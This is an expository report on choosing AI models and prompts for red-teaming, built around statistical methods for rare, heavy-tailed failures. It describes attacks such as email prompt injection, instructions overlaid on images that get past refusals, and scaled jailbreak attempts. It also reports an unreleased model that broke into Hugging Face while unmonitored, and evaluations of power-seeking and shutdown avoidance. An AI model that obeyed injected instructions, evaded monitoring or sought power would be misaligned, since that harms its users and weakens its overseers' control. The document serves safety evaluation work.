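# Expert versus random selection of AI models for red-teaming when severe failures are rare and heavy-tailed

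## Red-teaming and how its targets are chosen

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail in harmful ways in order to find the failures before others do. A tester might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, or hide a command in an email to see whether an AI assistant follows it. The name comes from war games, where a "red team" played the enemy against a "blue team". People in computer security adopted the name for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a network on the owner's behalf.

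The term is used more loosely in AI. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods and that the field had no best practices for it. Some people use the term for nearly any probe of what a model can do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, as well as attackers.

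Red-teaming can prove that a failure exists, but finding none proves much less, since another prompt or another day of work might have exposed one. CSET therefore advises reading red-teaming results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, not as an assurance of safety. Because no team can test everything, the results depend heavily on what the team chose to test.

A red team cannot test every possible input to even one model. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 different strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but a machine that tried a billion of them every second would get through only about 3 × 10^16 in a year. Real conversations run much longer than ten words, and the same prompt can produce a harmless answer ninety-nine times and a harmful one the hundredth. Red teams may also have many systems to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's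 investment in AI produced so many products that fully manual testing became impractical, and the team built a software tool, PyRIT, to automate part of the work. Automation lets a team test more, but still only a small fraction of what is possible.

Somebody has to decide which models, deployments or prompts to test, and this decision is called triage. In expert triage, people who know the systems or the risks choose by judgement. In random triage, the organisers use a lottery in which they know every candidate's chance of selection, called its inclusion probability. These probabilities need not be equal.

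### Three levels of choice

Triage happens at three levels, and a unit of budget buys something different at each.

The highest-level choice is which model to test, meaning the trained system itself. The unit at this level is a campaign, which OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines as a specifically scoped effort to test a particular model or system. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers who spoke 45 languages between them and had access to successive snapshots of the model for several months, according to the company's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. No evaluator can run many campaigns of that size. Choosing a model also means choosing which version to test. Testing an early version without safeguards helps to show which new risks its abilities bring, but doesn't reveal gaps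 in the planned safeguards.

The next level is the deployment, which is a model inside a product with particular tools, data and users. The same language model can help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and a mistake in the second job can do far more damage. Some failures exist only at this level. For example, a scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction, and an assistant that summarises the inbox follows it and shows the user a malicious link. The fault is in the connection between model and mailbox, so testing the model alone could miss it. CSET observed that most red-teaming exercises nevertheless focus on single models in isolation. At this level, one unit of budget covers an operation against a whole system. Microsoft's team had conducted over 80 operations by October 2024, or roughly two operations a month since the start of 2021, covering more than 100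 products.

At the bottom is the choice of prompts or scenarios. The unit here is a single run, often a few seconds of computing. Write p for the failure probability, the chance that one run of a given prompt or scenario produces a failure. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each run, 100 runs give slightly less than a 10% chance of catching it, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 runs. The results also depend on which kinds of input testers try. In one Microsoft operation on a model that accepted both text and images, the model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when testers overlaid the same kind of instruction on an image. A team that tested only text would have reported that the model was fairly safe.

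These differences in resources affect the comparison between expert and random selection. Adding a thousand random prompts to a test takes few resources, but adding one random model can require a whole campaign, with its own staff, access agreements and weeks of work. The differences also mean that evidence about selection at one level does not automatically apply to another. For example, an algorithm's success at picking prompts does not show whether a panel of experts can pick models well.

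### How developers choose

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In practice, the policy covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. It can also cover an old model whose circumstances change, for instance when OpenAI releases its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases.

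Every covered model then goes through a set of automated tests. Human expert red-teaming belongs to a later tier of "deep dives", which the Safety Advisory Group can request when it wants more evidence. Models are not chosen at random for these deep dives. When a model scores below the preset warning levels, the group may recommend no further action, and then nobody learns what a deep dive would have found. Models that OpenAI compresses or fine-tunes from one that stayed under the "High" threshold also ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. These exemptions are sensible if the automated tests and the judgments about capability jumps are reliable. OpenAI could check whether they are by running deep dives on a few randomly chosen low scorers.

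People also use judgement to decide what to test within a campaign. OpenAI said in 2024 that its internal teams set the first testing priorities based on what they know of a model's abilities, and that outside experts later refine or widen the focus. Threat modelling, which means working out who might do harm with a system and how, comes before the testing.

The framework's text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026. Its Astra model is an example of how the trigger works. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the framework. After more evaluations, OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. It was the first rating at that level for any of the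 company's models. The worrying early result led to more testing of the same model, as targeted triage is supposed to do, but this also means that the most suspected model gets the most opportunities to fail.

By then OpenAI was revising its framework. Its August 18 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, said the company needed a broader approach that extended beyond the current framework. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety of training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began assessments inside the company. These assessments, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as independent evaluations of alignment, safeguards and monitoring, add other experts' judgement to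 OpenAI's own.

OpenAI revised its safety rules partly because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This was a decision about monitoring rather than red-teaming, and one miss doesn't show how often experts choose well. But the same mistake can happen in red-teaming if people direct their attention by expected ability, because they will give too little of it to a system they underrate. OpenAI now requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models above a set level of capability, though this adds roughly 20% to computing costs.

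Anthropic's written policy comes closer to covering every model. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic still selects among models that only its own staff use. It includes those it determines could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those of models in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

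None of this involves random selection. Full coverage also doesn't determine how deeply Anthropic examines each model, and the company expects to analyse similar models together. It looks for outside reviewers who are expert, candid and free from conflicts of interest, and it requires a full external review only when a report both covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions.

For more advanced models, Anthropic plans to develop its internal red-teaming until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders for the flaws they report. This would compare two groups of searchers on the same safeguards, but it would not show whether the company had picked the right models or safeguards to search.

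Microsoft's account is older, covering work up to October 2024, but it gives the most detail on how a working red team reasons. The team begins an operation by deciding which vulnerabilities to target, and it does not choose them at random. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it, starts from harms that could plausibly occur in the real world, and works backwards to the routes an attacker could take. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of malicious instructions in base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Large models can often read base64 but a small model may not, so testing a small model for such attacks "would likely be a waste of resources".

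The base64 rule is probably a good one, but it shows a drawback of expert triage. Under a strict version of the rule, a small model has an inclusion probability of zero for that class of attack. If some small model can read base64, perhaps because its training data contained a lot of it, the team will not find out from its own testing. The same can happen with any class of failures that the experts' criteria do not cover. Capability is the main criterion at OpenAI and a major one at Anthropic, so both companies could miss the same kind of failure if capability is a poor guide to it. Microsoft's second question, about where people use a system, is a partial remedy, since its red team notes that a system need not be state-of-the-art to cause harm.

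### Legal thresholds and public testing

European and Californian lawmakers have set their own criteria for which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the text adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to belong to that class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has a similar category of frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet both regimes, applies to models in either class. These models go through automated evaluations before deployment, and OpenAI considers further evidence, such as expert red-teaming, when it judges whether a model has reached a new risk tier. The legal definitions determine which models are covered and OpenAI's judgement determines how closely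 they are examined, so again neither is decided at random.

Some risks get little testing before release. OpenAI considers many dangers of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, better handled by monitoring after deployment. If red-teamers find few severe manipulation failures before release, this may be partly because few people looked for them.

The two OpenAI documents also differ on what counts as severe. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. For the legal regimes, the company uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet only the second definition. Anyone comparing two ways of choosing targets has to set the threshold for severity in advance, because a tester who sets it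 afterwards can pick one that favors either method.

Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have worked largely through voluntary agreements with developers, so they choose mostly from models whose developers agreed to take part. Even a random sample from such a pool would represent only those models.

### The question, stated exactly

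In a matched comparison, do models picked by experts show a greater number of severe failures than models picked at random from the same pool? A comparison is matched if the evaluators test both groups at about the same time, with the same depth, access and scoring. A failure is severe if it reaches a level of harm that the evaluators set before testing starts.

The natural measure is lift, which is the failure rate among the chosen items divided by the rate expected from random choice. For example, a pool of 200 deployments might include 10 with a severe failure that the standard test would reveal. If experts choose 20 deployments and 4 of those fail, their rate is 20%. Random choice would average 5%, so the lift is 4. A lift of 1 would mean that the experts did no better than random choice.

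Counting failures gives them equal weight, though some do far more harm than others. Severity-weighted lift uses the total harm found instead. Suppose the ten failures in the pool add up to 100 units of harm, the experts' four account for 6 units, and a single failure they missed accounts for 80. A random draw of 20 deployments covers a tenth of the pool, so it finds 10 units on average. The experts' severity-weighted lift is 6 divided by 10, or 0.6, even though they found four times as many failures as a random draw would on average.

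The lottery's average is misleading too. Nine random draws in ten would miss the 80-unit failure, so an evaluator who ran the lottery once would most likely find very little. With heavy-tailed harms, where a few extreme cases can make up much of the total, neither measure is enough alone.

An unmatched comparison can show a large lift from expert selection even when the experts choose no better than chance. Suppose experts pick a newly released model, which is tested for a 40-hour week, while the random pick is an old model that gets one hour. Both models have the same flaw, which appears once in a thousand runs, and testers manage 100 runs an hour. The week allows 4,000 runs and a 98% chance of finding the flaw, while the hour allows 100 runs and a chance of slightly less than 10%. Over many such pairs, expert selection would seem about ten times as good as random selection, but the difference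 would come entirely from the extra testing hours.

Model age can also bias the comparison if the experts choose from this month's releases while the random draw covers the whole back catalogue. The bias could run in either direction. Users may already have found an old model's worst flaws and its developer may have repaired them, or the old model may have weaker safeguards than anything released since. Putting new and old models into one pool and using both methods to select from it removes this bias. If the experts then do better by favouring new models, their lift over random selection is real, but anyone might be able to get the same lift by testing the newest models, without paying for expertise.

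Differences in access can distort results as badly as differences in time. OpenAI runs its capability evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. If red-teamers tested the experts' pick in that form but the random pick with its ordinary safeguards, the experts would again look better for reasons unrelated to their choice.

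No published study appears to have made the matched comparison for AI models. Developers and red teams record what they find in the systems they choose, but they rarely have comparable records for the systems they pass over. Their existing records supply the numerator of the lift ratio, but estimating the denominator requires testing some randomly chosen systems.

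## What heavy-tailed failures look like in AI systems

People who call AI failures "heavy-tailed" may be describing how failure probability varies across prompts or how harm varies across failures. Both affect how much a flaw matters. A few prompts often produce failures while most almost never do, and although most failures do little damage, a few may do a great deal. Researchers have measured the distribution of failure probability directly on real models, but there is much less evidence about the distribution of harm.

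Testers who judge prompts by how often they fail, rather than by their average harm, can focus on the wrong ones. Suppose prompt A fails once in ten runs and does 1 unit of harm per failure, while prompt B fails once in 10,000 runs and does 100,000 units. On average, B does 10 units of harm per run and A does 0.1. But a tester who runs each prompt 100 times will almost certainly see A fail and has only a 1% chance of seeing B fail, so the tester would rank A first based on those results.

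### How failure probability varies across prompts

A failure too rare to show up in testing can still happen regularly in use, because popular models answer billions of queries a day. If a failure has probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a one-in-a-million failure, that chance is only 0.1% in 1,000 runs. A million runs produce one failure on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is 63%, because some batches of a million contain several failures and others none. In ten million runs, at least one failure is nearly certain.

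Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how common such low probabilities are. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models and had an automated judge score the answers. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When its answers were randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

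The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more after about 1,000. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two attacks when the number and arrangement of attempts changed. An evaluator who screens many models briefly and then tests only the worst scorers in depth may therefore miss the models that would do worst in the deeper tests.

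Some of these rare failures may be mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of requests if each were sampled 10,000 times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* does not establish how many of its extra successes were incoherent outputs that passed the evaluator. For more than four-fifths of the requests, the judge used by Angell and colleagues flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 answers, which suggests that false alarms do not explain most of what they found. If false alarms were the main explanation, the judge would have to misjudge the other models' answers much more often than Olmo's.

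Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the shape near zero of the distribution of per-attempt success rates across prompts. They used data from repeated jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful prompts on models that included versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Across the whole set, the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded shrinks much more slowly, roughly as k^(−b) after k attempts per prompt.

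The two patterns are consistent if many prompts have success probabilities very close to zero. After k attempts, the prompts still unbroken are mostly those with a probability below about 1/k. If the share of prompts below any small probability p is proportional to p^b, the unbroken share is proportional to k^(−b). With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would only halve the number of unbroken prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, each of these relationships implies the other. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the pattern because attackers broke every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no group of nearly unbreakable prompts.

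Small changes in wording can greatly change a prompt's chance of getting a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the most harmful paraphrase. Testing one phrasing is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a question in general. This sensitivity to wording also limits how well experts can choose prompts, because they may know which topics are dangerous without knowing which of 25 ordinary phrasings will get a harmful answer.

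### Measuring rare failures with fewer runs

Running 313 requests 10,000 times each takes more than three million outputs per model, and the estimated failure rates are still rough. If a request fails ten times in 10,000 runs, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. Angell and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events.

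Researchers can estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers by sampling from an "unsafe" version, made by altering the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common. They correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are harmful, and the original model is a thousand times less likely than the unsafe version to produce each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/1,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × (1/1,000) ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling 1,000 answers from the original model would probably have found no harmful ones.

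The altered version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it mostly writes harmful answers that the original would almost never give, nearly all the weights are tiny and a few samples determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models and search for the mixture that gives the steadiest results. Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and matched those from 10,000 ordinary runs. But 10,000 runs are too few to check probabilities far below one in 10,000, so the smallest estimates, such as one in eight million, depend on the method being sound.

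The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. The experiments covered single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering. The method also estimates the failure probability of prompts already chosen, so it makes each prompt less work to test but does not help evaluators choose prompts.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Evaluators also need to know about prompts they have not tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to predict how bad the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. Each prompt has an "elicitation probability", the probability that it produces a failure, even if it has never visibly failed. The forecast for the deployment is based on the highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

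Their "Gumbel-tail" method has six steps (the logarithms are natural):

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each is. The third-highest of 1,000, for example, has a rarity S of about 3/1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through those ten points. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
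5. Extend the line to a rarity of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel, has a tail that becomes straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting the Gumbel, then test whether it works.

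The "1-in-100" level is the failure probability that only one prompt in 100 exceeds. Suppose, for example, that a prompt at that level fails once in 10,000 runs and one at the 1-in-1,000 level fails once in 1,000. These probabilities are 10^(−4) and 10^(−3), so a tenfold increase in rarity multiplied the exponent by 3/4. The straight line means that each further tenfold increase does the same, so the exponent goes from −3 to −2.25 at the 1-in-10,000 level and to about −1.69 at the 1-in-100,000 level, where the failure probability is about 2%. An evaluator who had seen failures only at rates of one in 1,000 or lower would therefore expect a deployment of 100,000 prompts to include one that fails about once in 50 runs. Multiplying the probability by ten at each step would have given 10%.

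Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance, and they computed the probability that Claude models from 2024 would reply with a specific harmful sentence or keyword. They compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical prompts instead of the worst ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, where an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

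| What the method forecasts | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability among the deployment prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set failure probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure if each prompt runs once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, so individual forecasts of the worst prompt can be far off, although 72% of them landed within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The last row of the table covers the risk that many prompts, each with a tiny failure probability, can together make a failure likely. A search for the single worst prompt would miss this risk.

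The method did better in two smaller tests. In one, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.17. In the other, they gave a model up to 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer writes) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error was 0.06, against 0.12 for the baseline. The probabilities were often large to begin with, which leaves less room for an error of several orders of magnitude.

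Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, and their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

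They explain two ways the straight line can underestimate the worst case. The tail may bend upward beyond the tested range, or deployment may include a rare kind of prompt missing from the test. In their example, one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. No forecast based only on common prompts can predict the rare kind if scores on common prompts carry little information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum respond by retraining the model to make its tail easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error 14-fold to 60-fold in their two main experiments.

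Expert selection could help test a rare kind of prompt. An expert who knows that attackers have started using a new technique can include it in the test, whereas a random sample of ordinary traffic may need to be enormous to contain one example. This only helps with techniques the expert has thought of.

Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose which of two models should write red-teaming prompts when the goal is to find the most effective prompt within a fixed computing budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes better prompts than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they assumed that each one uses 10 to 100 times as much of the budget. The method uses 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model to forecast which would do better with the whole budget.

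Across 223 settings, the forecasting method chose correctly 63% of the time. Always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time, and a coin flip 50%. When the true difference between the two options exceeded a factor of 100, the method was right 79% of the time. In one case, Sonnet's prompts were better and improved faster as their number grew, but the forecast correctly favoured buying ten times as many from Haiku. These results are evidence that a small sample can guide where to search next, at least when an algorithm is choosing between two sources of prompts.

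### When a few failures do most of the harm

The methods so far count a failure as a failure, however bad it is. The usual simple model for harm with a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Set the smallest failure worth counting at 1 unit of harm, and let S be the harm from a randomly chosen failure. Then, for any s of at least 1,

P(S > s) = s^(−α).

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.5, about 3% of failures cause more than 10 units of harm and one in 1,000 causes more than 100.

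A short calculation gives the share of all harm that comes from the worst cases. The worst fraction q of failures are those above s = q^(−1/α). When α is greater than 1, the average failure does α/(α − 1) units of harm, and the average failure above s does s times as much. The worst fraction q therefore accounts for q × s of the total, which is

q^(1 − 1/α).

With α = 1.5, the worst 1% of failures cause about 22% of the harm (0.01^(1/3)). *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* applies the same formula to wealth in the United States, where α is about 1.1, and finds that the richest 20% hold about 86% of it. That paper and some others give the exponent of the probability density instead, which is α + 1.

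The largest failure in a sample grows with the sample size. Among n failures, about n × s^(−α) do more than s units of harm. That number falls to one when s = n^(1/α), which is roughly the harm done by the worst failure. With α = 1.5, the worst of 1,000 failures does around 100 units of harm, and the worst of a million does around 10,000.

| Tail index α | Share of harm from the worst 1% | Approximate largest of 1,000 failures | Average | Variance |
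|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 10 | finite | finite |
| 2 | 10% | 32 | finite | infinite |
| 1.5 | 22% | 100 | finite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 66% | 530 | finite | infinite |
| 0.7 | not defined | 19,000 | infinite | infinite |

When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the usual error bars around an average are unreliable. The average still settles down with more data, but slowly. Halving the error takes four times as much data when the variance is finite, and about eight times as much when α = 1.5. This affects any comparison of expert and random picks by total harm. If each group contains 20 randomly chosen failures, about four in five groups will include none of the worst 1%, so the result may depend on which group happened to include an extreme failure.

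When α is 1 or less, even the average is infinite, so the average of the observed cases keeps climbing as more come in. With α = 0.7, ten times as much data typically makes the average 2.7 times as large. Severity-weighted lift then has no stable baseline, because its denominator is the average harm that random picks would find. An evaluator may prefer to look for the single worst failure, which search methods called "extreme bandits" are designed to find.

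No real harm is infinite, since there are only so many people and so much money. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) also notes that nobody can be sure that a real dataset comes from a distribution with an infinite mean. Analysts can make the mean finite by cutting the distribution off at a maximum loss, but the mean then depends on the maximum they choose. With α = 0.7, a maximum ten times higher roughly doubles the mean.

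### What the records of harm show

Nobody appears to have published a tail index for harm from AI failures, measured in money, injuries or deaths. The closest data come from incident databases. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of several kinds of harm from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5.

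We would expect those counts if a few incidents did most of the damage, but they can't establish it, because the ratings rank incidents without measuring how much worse one is than another. If a 5 is ten times as bad as a 1, the ten worst incidents did less than a tenth as much financial harm as the 1,166 mild ones, but if a 5 is 10,000 times as bad, the ten worst did more than 80 times as much.

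The way incidents enter the databases also biases the data. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that the AI Incident Database, which supplies the MIT tracker's reports, relies on the media and so under-represents minor events. This can make a tail look heavier than it is. If an incident that is four times as harmful is twice as likely to make the news, a true tail index of 2 will look like 1.5. *RiskNet* (2026) fitted a power law to AI incidents, with an exponent of about 2.53, but it measured the number of news reports about each incident, and a minor failure can attract many reports if it is amusing.

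Researchers can also rate the severity of errors in controlled tests. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open models and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). A stretched exponential, which can fall more slowly than an ordinary exponential, best fitted the scores for 13 models. A power law with a cut-off was the best fit for four, an ordinary exponential for another four, and a pure power law for none. Models with nearly the same error rate could also differ clearly in how many of their errors were serious, so an evaluator who chooses models by error rate alone would miss that difference.

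Wang also tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The prediction came within a factor of 1.5 for 4 of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. Mild failures gave some idea of which models would do worst, but they were a poor guide to how many severe failures to expect.

These results can't show how heavy the tail of harm is, because the scale stops at 4 and measures how wrong an answer is, not what happens to someone who relies on it. The tail also depends heavily on how scores convert to harm. Wang borrows a formula for earthquakes, whose magnitudes are logarithmic, so each extra point stands for a fixed multiple of shaking. Nobody has shown that the error scale works this way, but if each point meant ten times as much harm, even an exponential distribution of scores would become a power law in harm.

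Insurers also lack these numbers, which they need to set prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls developing actuarial tables for AI losses an industry priority. In the meantime, it proposes using red-teaming to set an upper bound on severity, but worse failures may exist that the red team did not find. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its severity scale against losses from software outages and cyberattacks but does not estimate real claim rates for AI agents. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) adds a heavy tail to a model of ordinary machine failures and suggests that experts choose the tail's weight. The heavy tail in such a model is an assumption, so it isn't evidence that the real tail is heavy.

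Among risks similar to AI failures, cyber losses are the best measured. The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for them, low enough for an infinite mean. It reports 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, which come from causes such as fraud and system failures. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly followed infinite-mean distributions, regardless of business sector. With α = 0.65, the total of a large set of losses is on average only about three times the largest single loss, however many losses the set contains.

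The raw figures show the same spread. The IMF puts most direct reported losses from cyberattacks at around $0.5 million and extreme ones at $2.5 billion or more, at least 5,000 times as much. The insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025) reported on a study of more than 9,000 cyber claims. The claims ranged from about $1,000 to over $500 million, and only eight exceeded $100 million.

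In data on identity thefts, a power law may describe only the largest events. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) found a tail index of about 0.7, but only for events with more than about 70,000 stolen identities. A stretched exponential fitted better when the analysis included smaller events.

The heavy tail of AI harm is therefore an inference. The comparison with cyber losses is strongest when the harm is itself a cyberattack, such as an AI agent breaking into a network or leaking customer records. It is weaker for bad medical advice or discrimination, where harm may build up through many moderate cases. Another reason to expect a heavy tail is that many companies build on the same few models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that when such a model fails, every insured company that relies on it can suffer a loss at the same time. One flaw could then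 cause thousands of losses, even if each is modest.

An evaluator who needs a value for α has to assume one, and that assumption can determine where the budget goes. If α is 3, the worst 1% of failures cause about 5% of the harm, so a team that finds many ordinary failures covers most of it. If α is 1.1, the worst 1% cause about two-thirds of the harm, and the same team could miss most of it.

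## When an expert ranking should beat a random draw

Suppose an evaluator can test k of N items, and one item is far worse than the others. A lottery picks the worst item with probability k/N, while experts with a lift of L on that item pick it with probability Lk/N. With 200 deployments and 20 tests, the lottery has a 10% chance of picking the worst deployment, and experts with a lift of 3 have a 30% chance. The highest possible lift is N/k, which is 10 here, because experts with that lift would pick the worst deployment every time.

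Picking a bad deployment doesn't guarantee that testers will see it fail. But in a matched comparison, both groups get the same test. If that test exposes the failure half the time, the chance of seeing a failure falls from 10% to 5% for the random draw and from 30% to 15% for the expert ranking, so the lift is still 3.

The same reasoning extends to the whole pool. Write h for the harm an item would do and L for the experts' lift on that item, meaning their chance of picking it divided by k/N. Their expected severity-weighted lift is then

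(sum of h × L) ÷ (sum of h),

which is an average of the lifts on individual items, weighted by harm. If one failure accounts for 70% of the harm, experts with a lift of 3 on that failure and 1 on everything else have a severity-weighted lift of 2.4. With a lift of 1 on the big failure and 3 on all the rest, they would get only 1.6. When one item dominates the total, the experts' chance of picking it is nearly the whole comparison.

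Experts have only k picks, so favoring some items means picking others less often, and their lifts across all N items must average 1.

### When ratings are off by a factor

A simple model of expert error predicts the lift from ratings of a given accuracy. Suppose experts rate the severity of every failure in a pool before any testing, and the evaluator then tests the highest-rated ones. Each rating is the true severity multiplied by a random error, which is independent of the severity and equally likely to raise or lower the rating. The error is log-normal, and its logarithm has standard deviation σ. If σ is log 3, or about 1.1, roughly two-thirds of the ratings fall within a factor of three of the truth.

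Let severity have a Pareto distribution with tail index α, and write x for the logarithm of severity and z for the logarithm of the rating. An evaluator who knows z can work out the likely values of x:

1. Before anyone sees the rating, the probability density of x is proportional to exp(−αx), starting at x = 0 for the smallest failure that counts.
2. For a given x, the density of z is proportional to exp(−(z − x)²/(2σ²)).
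3. By Bayes' rule, the density of x given z is proportional to the product, exp(−αx − (z − x)²/(2σ²)).
4. Completing the square turns the product into exp(−(x − (z − ασ²))²/(2σ²)), times a factor that doesn't depend on x.

The result is a bell curve centred on z − ασ², cut off at zero. For high ratings the cut-off hardly matters.

Tweedie's formula gives the same answer with less derivation. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, describe it as a way to separate good product ideas from ideas that were lucky in testing. The formula adds σ² times the slope of the log density of observed log-ratings to the observed log-rating z. At high log-ratings, the density falls like exp(−αz), so the slope is −α and the best estimate is again z − ασ².

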